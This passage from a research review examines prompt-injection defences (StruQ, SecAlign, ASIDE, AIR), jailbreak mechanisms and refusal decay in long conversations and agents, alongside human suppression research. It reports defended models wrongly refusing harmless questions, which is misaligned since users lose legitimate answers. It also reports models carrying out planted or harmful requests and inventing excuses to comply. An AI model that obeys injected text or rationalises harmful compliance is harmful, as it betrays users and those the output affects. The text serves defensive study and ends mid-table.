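In both models, the signals designed to detect or name an injection were better at picking out attacks that failed. Attention, the role probe and the exposure probe were better at picking out attacks that succeeded, although the exposure probe's training labels also marked only whether an attack was present. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model may easily recognise a blatant attack and reject it for that reason, while a subtler one may influence the model without being strongly recognised.

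The successful and failed attacks were different texts, so they may also have differed in length, style or source. The researchers had strengthened some attacks until they worked by adding a passage that presented the planted instruction as authoritative, which could by itself make outside text look more like a system message. These strengthened attacks account for 234 of the 569 successes with Gemma. They account for only 53 of the 800 successes with Qwen, where the role probe showed an even larger gap, so the added passage can't be the main explanation there. The test used one prompt format and adapted several of the signals from other settings, so it is a poor basis for ranking the signals.

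Other work that Gupta and Tembey cite supports the distinction. In a study of six models, a detector identified injections perfectly but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed, while a probe trained on attack success scored 0.953. In another study, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when the planted text looked to the model least like a user's message, and 70 percent of the time when it looked most like one. Recognizing an injection isn't enough to resist it either. In 47 percent of the 634 turns where a probe registered an injection in Qwen3-8B, the model explicitly discussed the risk but then took no defensive action.

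A model can also recognise an attack without mentioning it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an example in which Claude reads search results secretly designed to manipulate it. The words "injection" and "fake" appeared in the J-space as Claude read, according to *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research. The news site Forkast describes a case in which an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results. The reply did not mention the fabrication, but the J-lens list included "fraud", "poison", "fake" and "injection".

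The word list isn't enough to support Forkast's interpretation of this as a facade of compliance. A model may have good reasons not to comment on a suspicious source, and an ordinary answer is often what a user wants. The readout also doesn't show that recognizing the attack affected the answer. To test that, researchers could delete the words from the J-space and see whether Claude then trusted the search results. In Qwen and Gemma, J-lens scores showed that the attack words were more prominent when attacks failed. This could be because recognition helped the models resist, or because crude attacks are easier both to name and to resist.

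### Training a model to leave planted instructions alone

The best-known trained defences start from an old problem in computer security. Early telephone networks sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could get free calls by blowing a toy whistle of the right pitch. Engineers solved this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) propose the same solution for language models, with one channel for the developer's instructions and another for data such as web pages.

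A language model still receives a single sequence of tokens, so the separation has to come from formatting and training. StruQ reserves special marker tokens for the boundary between instructions and data. A program in front of the model inserts them and removes any imitation from the data. Chen and colleagues then train a base model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction planted in the data. For instructions $p$, data $d$, planted instruction $i'$ and the correct answer $y$ to the original task, training lowers

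$$-\log P(y \mid p,\; d + i')$$

The model learns to answer as if the planted instruction were absent. On Llama and Mistral models, this training brought the success rate of every hand-written attack below 2 percent. Automatically refined attacks were harder to stop. On Llama, the success rate fell from 97 to 9 percent for one kind, but only from 97 to 58 percent for another.

*SecAlign* (2024) also shows the model what not to write. Each training example pairs a prompt $x$ containing a planted instruction with two answers: $y_w$, which carries out the user's task, and $y_l$, which obeys the planted instruction. Developers can generate these pairs automatically, because the preferred answer is always the one to the user's task. The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation, which lowers

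$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(y_l \mid x)}{P_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $P_0$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences from $P_0$. The loss falls as the model favours the user's task over the planted one by a wider margin than $P_0$ does.

Both methods reward only the right output. Unlike activation consistency training, which works on the hidden states, they don't specify how the model should produce that output. The model could learn to recognise that an instruction comes from an untrusted source, or it could learn any simpler rule that gives the same answers on the training examples.

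### Shortcuts and delayed effects

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found signs that defended models rely on simple surface rules. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and measured how often models refused each one.

| Model | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no added defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
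| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no added defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

With StruQ, Llama's accuracy on the second question fell from 62 to 5 percent. In another test with five questions in a row, a Mistral model with StruQ became less likely to answer the later ones. The defended models seem to have learned to treat text near the end of a prompt as suspicious.

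The training examples make such a rule easy to learn. In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) built a training set by taking ordinary examples, adding an instruction from another example to the end of each one's data, and keeping the original answer as the correct one. A model that always skipped the last instruction in the data would do well on that set without learning to distinguish between sources.

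Skipping the second exam question was clearly a mistake if it appeared among the instructions, but not if it appeared in the part of the prompt reserved for data, where a defended model should skip even harmless questions. Li and colleagues' other findings don't depend on where the question appeared. Adding a single word common in attacks raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50 percent, while comparable technical words had no such effect. Accuracy on subjects outside the training data fell by up to 40 percent.

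Refusal rates can't show how far a defended model processed the text before skipping it. The model might have worked out the meaning of the second question or reacted only to its position. A defence that relies on position or vocabulary is likely to fail against an attack that lacks those features, and to discard harmless text that has them.

A model can also follow an instruction later that it disregarded at first. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) tested planted instructions on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a released model trained with a SecAlign-style method. The model resisted instructions that called for immediate action but carried out 11.8 percent of those that called for later action, always in a later turn. The researchers explain that by then the text was in the conversation history, which the model trusts, rather than in the channel for untrusted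 data.

Later tokens can still draw on the planted line, so the model has to disregard it again each time it writes, in circumstances that may look less and less like its training. A test that ends with the first reply can't detect a failure in a later one. It also can't detect when the planted line influences the answer without the model obeying it. Text the model is meant to ignore can have this effect even if it contains no instruction.

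### Marking untrusted text inside the model

In an ordinary model, the word "recommend" starts with the same vector whether the user typed it or a web page contained it. The model has to infer the source from the context, which takes several layers. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the starting vector instead. For every token of data, they rotate the embedding by 90 degrees, two numbers at a time:

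$$(a, b) \rightarrow (-b, a)$$

A token with the embedding (3, 1) in an instruction has the embedding (−1, 3) in data, which is the same vector rotated by 90 degrees. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs further training to learn what it means. The developer also has to know which text is data, as when an email program passes a message to the model.

In Llama-3.1-8B with the rotation, a probe could perfectly distinguish data from instructions from the start, and the distinction stayed clearer in later layers than it did with any alternative tested. The researchers also measured how often a direction that responds to instructions was wrongly active. In a standard model with the same training, it was wrongly active on 12 percent of data tokens and 39 percent of tokens in planted instructions. With the rotation, the figures were 5 and 15 percent.

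Zverev and colleagues tested whether the rotation itself made the model safer by removing it from only the planted instructions. The model then followed those instructions nearly twice as often. A safeguard can therefore begin at the bottom of the layer stack and still affect the output, which a strict version of the late-suppression hypothesis doesn't allow for. The rotation gives only partial protection, however. Averaged over six models, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark, but only from 45 to 36 percent on another. The models had no training against attacks, so these figures reflect the marking alone.

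A mark at the input might fade as layer after layer adds to the hidden state. Zverev and colleagues saw this with an earlier method, instructional segment embedding, which adds a learned vector to each token's embedding. The probe was perfect at first, but in later layers it did little better than on a standard model. Kariyappa and Suh therefore renew the mark at every layer. In their method, called AIR, each layer $j$ has its own learned vector for each level of trust, and the model adds the one for token $i$'s level $k_i$:

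$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + s_j^{k_i}$$

This adds about 400,000 parameters to a model with 8 billion. The researchers compared AIR with earlier ways of marking text, using the same preference training for each. They then ran attacks that were automatically optimized, with full access to the model's weights, to make the model print a fixed phrase.

| Model | Marker tokens only | Vector added at the input | AIR |
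|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

AIR did best in every model, but its lead was small in the largest one. All the methods were nearly perfect against simple hand-written attacks, but this is little evidence that they work, because even the undefended models obeyed at most 3.8 percent of those attacks. Marking every data token at the input worked better than marker tokens in two models and worse in the third, so more thorough marking isn't always better.

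The two papers used different tests, and only Kariyappa and Suh trained their models against attacks, so comparing the papers' results can't show whether rotating the input or marking every layer works better. Both papers tested fairly small models in single exchanges, so neither tested delayed instructions. Keeping the "data" mark on a web page for the rest of a conversation might prevent its text from gaining trust once it is part of the history, but this would need testing.

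### Keeping the text away from the model that acts

All these methods still let planted text into the model and rely on the model to handle it correctly. Zverev and colleagues contrast their approach with systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, which control the flow of instructions and data from outside the model. One way to do this is to divide the work between an acting model and a reading model. The acting model, which can send emails or make purchases, plans from the user's request alone. The reading model, which can't take such actions, processes the web page and passes on a limited result $z$.

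If $C$ is the text of the page and $a$ is what the acting model does, then

$$P(a \mid \text{request}, z, C) = P(a \mid \text{request}, z)$$

The page can influence the action only through $z$. A probe of the acting model can't find more of the planted line than $z$ contains, and the line can't affect a later turn unless $z$ includes it. Suppose a user asks which of three knives a reviewer preferred, and $z$ must be one of the three names. A planted line could still make the system choose the wrong knife, but it couldn't make the acting model send an email. This protection is weaker if $z$ is a free-form summary, because the summary can include the planted instruction.

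Commercial products use weaker forms of separation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* describes browser tests in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but only when a feature called Auto Mode was on. Auto Mode scans incoming text for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and separately blocks dangerous actions. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts. The scan reduces how often the model has to resist an attack, but text that gets past it still enters the model in full, so the model still needs its own resistance.

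Strict separation also rules out some useful work. A user may ask an assistant to carry out the steps in a colleague's email, which an acting model can't do if it never sees the email. The model has to read the email and follow only the steps the user meant. Whether it does so again depends on how it handles text it has already processed.

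## What does research on people say about ignoring and suppressing?

Psychologists have studied how well people can read something without acting on it since at least the 1930s. Some of this research concerns automatic processes, which run without intention or effort and are hard to control. The rest concerns inhibition, which means holding back a response, thought or memory that would otherwise occur. Both kinds of research suggest conditions under which disregarded content is likely to come back, and researchers can create similar conditions for a language model. Neither kind can show what happens inside the model.

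### Naming the ink and ignoring the word

Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, printed the names of five colours in inks that never matched them. Seventy students read 100 of these words aloud and took 2.3 seconds longer than with black print, a difference too small to be reliable. Another hundred students named the ink colours, which took 63.3 seconds for plain coloured squares and 110.3 seconds for the words, an increase of 74 percent. They corrected most of their mistakes, so the words affected their speed much more than their final answers.

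Stroop then had 32 students practise naming the ink colour of conflicting words, 200 words a day for eight days. Their times fell by about a third, and less than a quarter of that gain came from naming colours faster in general. So they got better at ignoring the words, but the words still slowed them down.

The practice also unexpectedly made the ink colors interfere with reading. The students averaged 34.8 seconds on the first reading test afterwards and 22.0 seconds a day later. Stroop concluded that reviving an old association is easier than strengthening a new one that competes with it.

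### How a habit forms and resists change

Reading is a habit of many years, so it's hard to tell from Stroop's results how much practice the effect needs. In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) trained four people in a new habit. They watched pairs of letters, each shown for a fifth of a second, and looked for any of four target letters. Each person's targets always came from one half of the alphabet, and the non-targets came from the other half. At first they detected just over half of the targets. After about 900 trials they detected 90 percent and had gradually stopped rehearsing the targets in their heads.

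After 2,100 trials, the researchers swapped the two halves and told the participants. Detection fell below its starting level and took about 2,100 more trials to return to 90 percent. In four other people, who had practiced with digits and consonants for about 20,000 trials, a similar swap cut detection of paired targets from about 80 to 20 percent, although all four had predicted that it would make no difference.

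Another experiment more closely resembles ignoring a passage. People searched one diagonal of a four-character display and ignored the other. Ordinary characters on the ignored diagonal did not impair detection. But when a character they had long practised detecting appeared there at the same moment as the real target, detection fell from 84 to 62 percent. False alarms stayed at 4 percent, so people did not mistake the character for a target. It apparently drew their attention away from the diagonal they were supposed to search.

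Shiffrin and Schneider treated automatic and controlled processing as two distinct modes. In 2006, Moors and De Houwer argued for dividing automaticity into features that can occur separately, such as being fast, efficient, unconscious or hard to control. A process that is hard to control may start without anyone intending it, or continue when someone tries to stop it. Likewise, Claude can continue a Spanish passage without using its J-space, which makes the process automatic in one sense, but that doesn't show that an instruction couldn't stop it.

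### A model with two pathways

A 1988 experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar made it hard to defend a strict division between automatic and controlled processing. They taught people to call four arbitrary shapes by colour names, then showed the shapes in conflicting colours. After one day of practice, the colour slowed people down when they named the shape, but the shape had no effect when they named the colour. After 20 days, this had largely reversed. By the usual tests, naming a colour is controlled when it competes with reading but automatic when it competes with a newly learned shape name.

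In *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) accounted for both results with a small neural network. One pathway ran from ink colours to spoken responses, and another ran from written words to the same responses. They trained the network on words ten times as often as on colours, so the word pathway grew stronger. They did not train it on cases where the word and the colour conflicted.

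Attention works by changing how responsive each pathway is. Halfway along a pathway, the unit for "red" has an activation of

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w + g - 4)}}$$

Here $w$ is the strength of the learned connection, and 4 is a handicap that keeps the unit quiet by default. The instruction sets $g$ to 4 for the pathway that the task needs, which cancels the handicap, and leaves it at 0 for the other. After training, $w$ was 2.63 for words and 2.20 for colours. The activations are then:

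| Task | Colour pathway | Word pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Name the ink colour | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Read the word | 0.14 | 0.93 |

When the task is to name the ink, the colour signal is much stronger than the word signal, so the network gives the right answer. But a word signal of 0.20 still reaches the responses, and if the word names a different colour, the network takes longer to reach the right answer. When the task is to read the word, the ignored colour contributes a signal of only 0.14. The connections from these units to the responses are also weaker in the colour pathway, so an ignored colour affects the answer even less.

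If more practice raised $w$ for words to 4, the same arithmetic would put the ignored word at 0.50, with no change in the instruction. If something else took up half the attention, so that $g$ for the colour pathway fell to 2, the colour signal would drop from 0.90 to 0.55 while the word stayed at 0.20. Suppression would then be weaker only because the wanted response had lost support.

Speed alone can't explain the results. In experiments that Cohen and colleagues cite, a colour didn't interfere with reading a word even when the colour appeared 400 milliseconds earlier. The network reproduces most of this pattern, but not all of the human data. For instance, a word shown well before the colour loses much of its effect on people, and the network doesn't reproduce this. The network is also given the instruction, with $g$ already set, whereas a language model first has to work out from the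 prompt what it should attend to.

### Blocking early or late

Psychologists argued for decades over a question much like the one behind the late-suppression hypothesis. Broadbent proposed in the 1950s that people filter out unattended input by simple features, such as its location, before they work out its meaning. Deutsch and Deutsch put forward the late-selection view in 1963, proposing that people analyse the meaning of all input and select only when they respond. Treisman suggested a compromise in which the filter weakens unattended input without removing it.

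The two-pathway model is closest to Treisman's view. The word signal is weaker from the middle stage on but doesn't disappear. Its strength depends on how well people can separate the word from the colour. Interference is sometimes more than twice as large when people name the ink of a printed word as when the colour and the word are in different places. To reproduce the smaller effect, Cohen and colleagues raised the handicap from 4 to 4.9, which lowers the ignored word's signal from 0.20 to 0.09.

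People can also hold back particular responses at the end of the process, but that seems to work less well. In a picture-naming experiment by Dunbar, people took 657 milliseconds to name an animal without a conflicting word. A conflicting animal name raised this to 781 milliseconds if it was one of the possible answers, and to 748 if it was not. Ruling out a response therefore removed only about a quarter of the interference. In the simulation, a handicap of 0.1 on the ruled-out responses reproduced this difference. The researchers chose that value to fit the data, so the match isn't independent evidence. However, they note that other experiments also found it easier to select by source than by response.

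Stroop interference also shrinks when most of the words in a test conflict with their ink color. The usual explanation is that people pay less attention to the words when conflict is frequent. Others argue that people learn which response tends to go with which word, which would mean they are using the words rather than ignoring them. A smaller interference score therefore doesn't always mean better suppression.

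### White bears

In the Stroop task, the unwanted word is in front of people the whole time. Thought suppression is different because the unwanted content has no source except the person's own mind and the instruction. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, had 34 students say whatever came to mind for two periods of five minutes. In one period the students tried not to think of a white bear, and in the other they tried to think of one. They rang a bell whenever they thought of it. Adding bell rings and spoken mentions gives these averages for each five-minute period:

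| Order of tasks | Trying not to think of it | Trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Suppression second | 7.3 | 16.4 |

During suppression, the bear came to mind more than once a minute, but much less often than when people tried to think about it, so suppression partly worked. The bear mostly returned when someone had finished a sentence and fallen silent. Surprisingly, people who had suppressed the thought afterwards had it about a third more often than people who had started by thinking about it.

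In a second experiment, the rebound was weaker when people had one specific thought to turn to instead of the bear. People without such a thought may use whatever is around them as a distraction, and each of those things could later remind them of the bear.

Every group in the first experiment was told to think about a white bear or to avoid thinking about it, so the results can't show whether suppression is worse than a mention with no instruction. Most tests of rebound in language models also lack this baseline.

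A later meta-analysis with the same title as the white bear paper, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (2001), found a small to moderate rebound, depending on the thought and on how researchers counted it. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, is more sceptical, describing the results as highly inconsistent and heavily influenced by experimental artefacts.

### Two processes and a limited capacity

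Wegner's 1994 paper, *Ironic processes of mental control*, explains suppression with two processes. An operating process searches for thoughts that fit the person's goal, such as thoughts of anything other than a white bear. A monitoring process checks for thoughts that don't fit, to detect failures. To recognise a white bear, the monitor presumably has to keep some representation of one available. The operating process needs much more mental capacity, so when capacity runs short, the monitor can dominate and make the unwanted thought more accessible.

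This predicts that people will be worst at suppressing something when they are busy with something else. In *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993), people recalled a happy or sad event and tried to put themselves in a particular mood. They succeeded when they had nothing else to do, but when they also had to rehearse a nine-digit number, their reported mood moved in the opposite direction.

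The evidence on thoughts fits the same pattern. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, note that earlier meta-analyses consistently found a rebound in the unwanted thought after suppression, but hardly any increase during it. Their own meta-analysis found the rebound whether or not people had an extra mental task, but found an increase during suppression only when they had one. An instruction not to think of something therefore tends to backfire straight away only when the person has too little mental capacity left to carry it out.

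### Keeping a memory out of mind

Suppression might also weaken the content itself. Anderson and Green tested this in 2001 with a method now called the think/no-think task. People learned pairs of unrelated words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". They then saw the first word of some pairs again, up to 16 times, and either recalled its partner or kept the partner out of mind. In a final test, they tried to recall the partners from all the pairs, including those not shown again. They recalled fewer of the suppressed words than of the words from pairs not shown again, and the gap grew with the number of times they had tried to suppress a word.

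Some attempts to repeat the result failed, but *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, a meta-analysis of 500 effects from 120 studies, found a consistent average effect of about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Recall of suppressed words was about 6 percent lower, and recognition 2 to 4 percent lower. The effect was about as large when people were given a new cue, such as "insect" for "roach", which suggests that suppression weakened the memory itself and not just its link to the original cue. The results varied a lot between studies, and the average effect leaves most of the memory intact.

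In research on directed forgetting, people are told to forget something after they have seen it. In one version, they study a list of words, are told they can forget it, and then study another. They later recall fewer words from the first list than people who were told to remember both, but they usually recognise those words just as well, so the words are still in memory but harder to retrieve. In the other version, an instruction to remember or forget follows each word. The instruction to forget usually impairs recognition too, probably because people stop rehearsing the word before they have stored it well. The timing of the instruction therefore seems to affect whether it hinders learning or only retrieval.

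### Evidence and news that people should discount

Jurors face a harder task, since they have to reach a verdict as if they had never heard a piece of evidence. The ignored-minus-absent measure applies the same standard to models. A typical experiment compares mock jurors who never hear the evidence with others who hear it before the judge tells them to disregard it. Wegner and colleagues cite experiments in which people were still influenced by such evidence, or by news they knew was untrue. In another they cite, irrelevant information swayed people's estimates of odds even though the researchers had offered them money to ignore it.

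A 2006 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence reliably shifted jurors' verdicts and that a judge's instruction to ignore it didn't necessarily remove its influence. Jurors seemed to comply better when the judge gave a reason for excluding the evidence.

People can keep relying on false information after it has been corrected. In a 1994 study by Johnson and Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still referred to the materials when they explained the fire. They did so less when the correction also supplied another cause.

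On average, corrections remove most of the effect of false information. Walter and Tukachinsky's 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies found a remaining correlation with a magnitude of about 0.05. Giving people an alternative cause probably helps because they can use it in place of the false information. This resembles the single distracting thought in the white bear experiment.

### Responses that return in a new place

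Research on animals gives the clearest evidence that an animal can stop showing a learned response but still retain it. In experiments by Bouton and others, a rat learns in one chamber that a tone comes before a mild shock, and begins to freeze when it hears the tone. The researchers then play the tone without the shock in a second chamber, with a different smell and floor, until the rat stops freezing. Psychologists call this extinction. When the rat returns to the first chamber, the tone makes it freeze again.

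This return of the response, known as renewal, can also occur in a third chamber where the rat has learned nothing about the tone, though it is often weaker there. The response can also come back after a delay, or after a few shocks without the tone. Bouton concluded that extinction adds a second meaning to the tone without erasing the first, and that the surroundings help determine which meaning applies. The first meaning carries over to new places fairly easily, while the second depends much more on where the animal learned it.

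### Five predictions for language models

These findings suggest some predictions about how safeguards in a model might behave. None follows strictly from the human evidence, and that evidence supports some of them better than others.

1. Interference grows with the strength of the habit. A forbidden word should be harder to keep out the more likely the model would be to say it without the prohibition. Stroop's results and the shape-naming experiment both support this, and Rana's tests of one-word answers already fit it. For a trained refusal, the competing habit would be whatever the base model learned to do with the same kind of text.

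2. Suppression weakens under load. A model should break a prohibition more often if it has to solve a hard problem or follow many other rules at the same time. To test this properly, researchers would also have to measure how often the word appears under the same load without a prohibition, since the extra task could change that as well.

3. Suppression fails in new contexts. A safeguard should work best on prompts that resemble the ones used to train it, and the older behaviour should return when the language, format or setting changes. The evidence from extinction also suggests an asymmetry, in which the original ability carries over to the new setting better than the refusal does.

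4. Watching for forbidden content keeps it active. If a model has to check its text against a concept, that concept should be more strongly represented than after a bare mention. The human evidence for this is mixed, since an increase during suppression appears mainly under load. The prediction is therefore most plausible in combination with the second one.

5. Blocking early works better than correcting late. A safeguard that separates unwanted content by its source, before the model uses it, should leave less influence than one that rules out particular responses at the end. In a model, "early" could refer to lower layers or to an instruction that comes before the text. The picture-naming results bear on the layers, and the experiments with jurors and directed forgetting bear more on the order of the text.

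The fourth and fifth predictions can conflict. A system has to recognise something early to block it early, and this may require keeping a representation of it available, as Claude had to do with "France".

### Where the comparison breaks down

A person in the white bear experiment hears the instruction once, and nothing in the room mentions bears after that. In a language model, the words "white bear" stay in the prompt, and attention can draw on their hidden states at every new token. An ironic process therefore isn't needed to explain why a concept persists in the model's answer. The prohibition also stays in the prompt, so there is less reason to expect a model than a person to lose track of it.

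A model also doesn't tire. The ten-thousandth token goes through the same layers and weights as the tenth, and a harder problem doesn't reduce the computation available for each token. Load could still matter, because attention weights add up to a fixed total, which the prohibition has to share with more text in a long prompt. But this mechanism differs from a person running short of mental capacity and might not have the same effects. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* found that models mostly kept control over their hidden states when algebra replaced simple copying, which is a reason to doubt that load affects models and people in the same way.

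Many of the human measurements don't transfer to models either. The Stroop effect is mostly a delay, and a model takes about the same time to compute each token with or without a conflict. The nearest equivalent is a smaller preference for the right answer, which Wang measured with redefined words. A model can also make errors where a person would only slow down, so a higher error rate in models doesn't by itself mean they process the word more automatically.

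The largest difference concerns memory. When a person keeps "roach" out of mind 16 times, the memory may become weaker. In an ordinary conversation, a model's weights don't change, and neither do the hidden states for text it has already processed. Sixteen refusals add text that may make another refusal more likely, but they don't weaken anything stored in the weights, and a new conversation starts without that text. The nearest equivalent to extinction is post-training, which does change the weights, so the evidence from rats is more relevant to trained refusals than to an instruction in a prompt.

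## How easily does suppressed content come back?

Two predictions from research on people are that a safeguard should fail under load and in contexts unlike its training. Researchers have tested refusal in both conditions, but the tests often mix the two because a very long conversation adds load and is also unusual.

### Long conversations and long reasoning

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models on two harmful requests. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same aim, and a classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

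| Reply | Safe replies, across models and requests |
|---|---|
| First | 85–100% |
| Sixth | 38–61% |
| 51st | 15–44% |

This decline could reflect suppression failing under load, the pressure the simulated user applied throughout, or both. The user's messages generally became less openly harmful as the conversation went on, while the model's replies kept getting worse, so the latest message alone can't explain the decline. The model's earlier concessions stay in the prompt and may make the next one more likely. Isolating the effect of load would have required equally long conversations about something harmless, with the harmful request only at the end.

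Other results suggest that the content of a conversation matters more than its length. In *TAF-MED* (2026), which covers 4,000 conversations with users who say they mean to treat themselves, unsafe medical guidance rose from 26.4 to 63.0 percent after a single follow-up message, which adds little length. Among conversations that began safely, 21.5 to 79.9 percent failed after the follow-up, depending on its type. By contrast, *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one harmless exchange on a related topic before each harmful request, and an internal refusal signal still fired 89.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.0 percent without the exchange.

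*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing length alone by adding up to 200,000 tokens of random filler to tasks for AI agents. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to 10 percent (according to the abstract) or about 40 percent (according to the results section). GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. At the greatest length, Grok could not complete even harmless tasks, so refusing less often did not make it more capable of harm. The researchers also suspect that some refusals in very long prompts are unrelated to safety training.

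The best support for the load prediction comes from tests of written reasoning. In a pilot test reported in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), one open model complied with 27 percent of harmful requests when its reasoning was cut short, 51 percent when it reasoned normally and 80 percent when it reasoned at length. In another model, the refusal signal weakened as reasoning grew longer, mostly in the late layers, which the researchers attribute to attention shifting away from the request. But more reasoning didn't always make the attack more successful. On GPT-5-mini, it succeeded 72 percent of the time at minimal reasoning effort, 76 percent at low effort and 68 percent at high effort.

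Models also differ greatly in how often their refusals last. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that had refused a request later carried it out. The rate was 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and at most 10 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 47 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60 percent for Mistral Large 3. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, was also at or below 10 percent, so a model's age and size alone don't explain the difference.

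### The same model in a new setting

The evidence from extinction in rats suggested that a model's abilities would carry over to a new setting better than its refusals. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, sent harmful requests to open models in ordinary chat, and then to the same models working as research agents, which plan a search, read web pages and write a report. They counted responses without standard refusal phrases and separately had another model judge which responses were refusals.

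| Model | No refusal phrase: chat | No refusal phrase: agent | Judged not a refusal: chat | Judged not a refusal: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 7% | 49% | 0% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 55% | 1% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 2% | 73% | 1% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16% | 77% | 1% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 87% | 0% | 32% |

Both measures show fewer refusals in the agent for every model, but the size of the drop differs between them. A report can avoid answering without a stock apology, so the phrase count probably exaggerates the drop.

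Probes on QwQ-32B's hidden states help explain the difference. They found little sign of harm while the model was reading web pages. When it wrote the final report, they found a clear harm signal but no clear refusal signal. As an agent, the model still recognised harm but did not refuse as it normally would. Unfamiliarity is probably not the only cause, because an agent also splits a request into steps that may each look harmless.

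A similar asymmetry appears when safety isn't at stake. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) presented the options for medical exam questions either all at once or over several turns. Spreading them out lowered the models' accuracy by 16.4 percentage points and the rate at which they declined to choose by 32.4 points. Withholding an answer therefore seems to be more easily disrupted than giving one.

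### Refusals lost through harmless training

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can weaken refusals even when none of the examples concern safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) examined open models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, code or science. On 313 harmful requests, with no attack, the share of unsafe answers rose from under 5 percent before this training to between 60 and 95 percent after it.

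When asked directly, the models still classified 95 to 99 percent of the requests as unsafe. But their written reasoning often included a made-up excuse for complying, such as that the user might be a researcher. Yong and Bach regenerated such sentences until the excuse was gone, then compared how the original and replacement sentences affected two internal signals, one for compliance and one for harm. The original sentences raised the compliance signal by 3.1 and lowered the harm signal by 2.9, while the replacements changed either by at most 0.2. Such excuses appeared in 20 to 60 percent of the unsafe answers, so they are only part of the explanation.

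Including as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning in one model's training kept its refusal rate above 95 percent. These examples were part of the same training run, so they prevented a drop in refusals rather than reversing one.

Ordinary fine-tuning has smaller effects. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), three models' harmfulness scores rose substantially after one pass through a general set of instructions, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on school maths weakened refusal in two models, though less than training on harmful examples did.

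Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, studied why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in Llama-3-8B. After the fine-tuning, the model's hidden states still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but a signal associated with compliance had increased. Refusals can also drop without a loss of safety. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data cut refusals from 34.2 to 1.9 percent on the training prompts, which a model has little reason to refuse.

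### Does a jailbreak lift a block or change the reading?

If a jailbreak only removes a block on answering, the model should still represent the request as harmful while it complies. But a jailbreak could also change how the model represents the request, in which case the block may never be triggered.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested 25 kinds of jailbreak on four older open models in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024, published at a language-processing conference in 2026). They computed a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks weakened the signal along this direction at the end of the request. This suggests that the jailbreaks changed how the models understood the request, but the size of the drop didn't correspond to how often a jailbreak succeeded. For example, one attack worked on a Qwen model 97 percent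 of the time with a fairly small drop.

The measurement may also mix harm with refusal, because models represent both near the end of the prompt. When Ball and colleagues instead derived the direction from all the tokens in the question, the drops were smaller in three of the four models. They describe their evidence as correlational.

They also found that different kinds of jailbreak change the hidden states in partly similar ways. For each kind, they computed the average change, then subtracted it during other kinds of attack that had previously succeeded. On average, at most 14 percent of those attacks still worked, compared with 57 to 71 percent after subtracting a random vector. The shared change could be weaker recognition of harm, a stronger tendency to comply, or both.

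*HARC* measured harm and refusal separately, at different tokens near the end of the prompt, and found different patterns for three general kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
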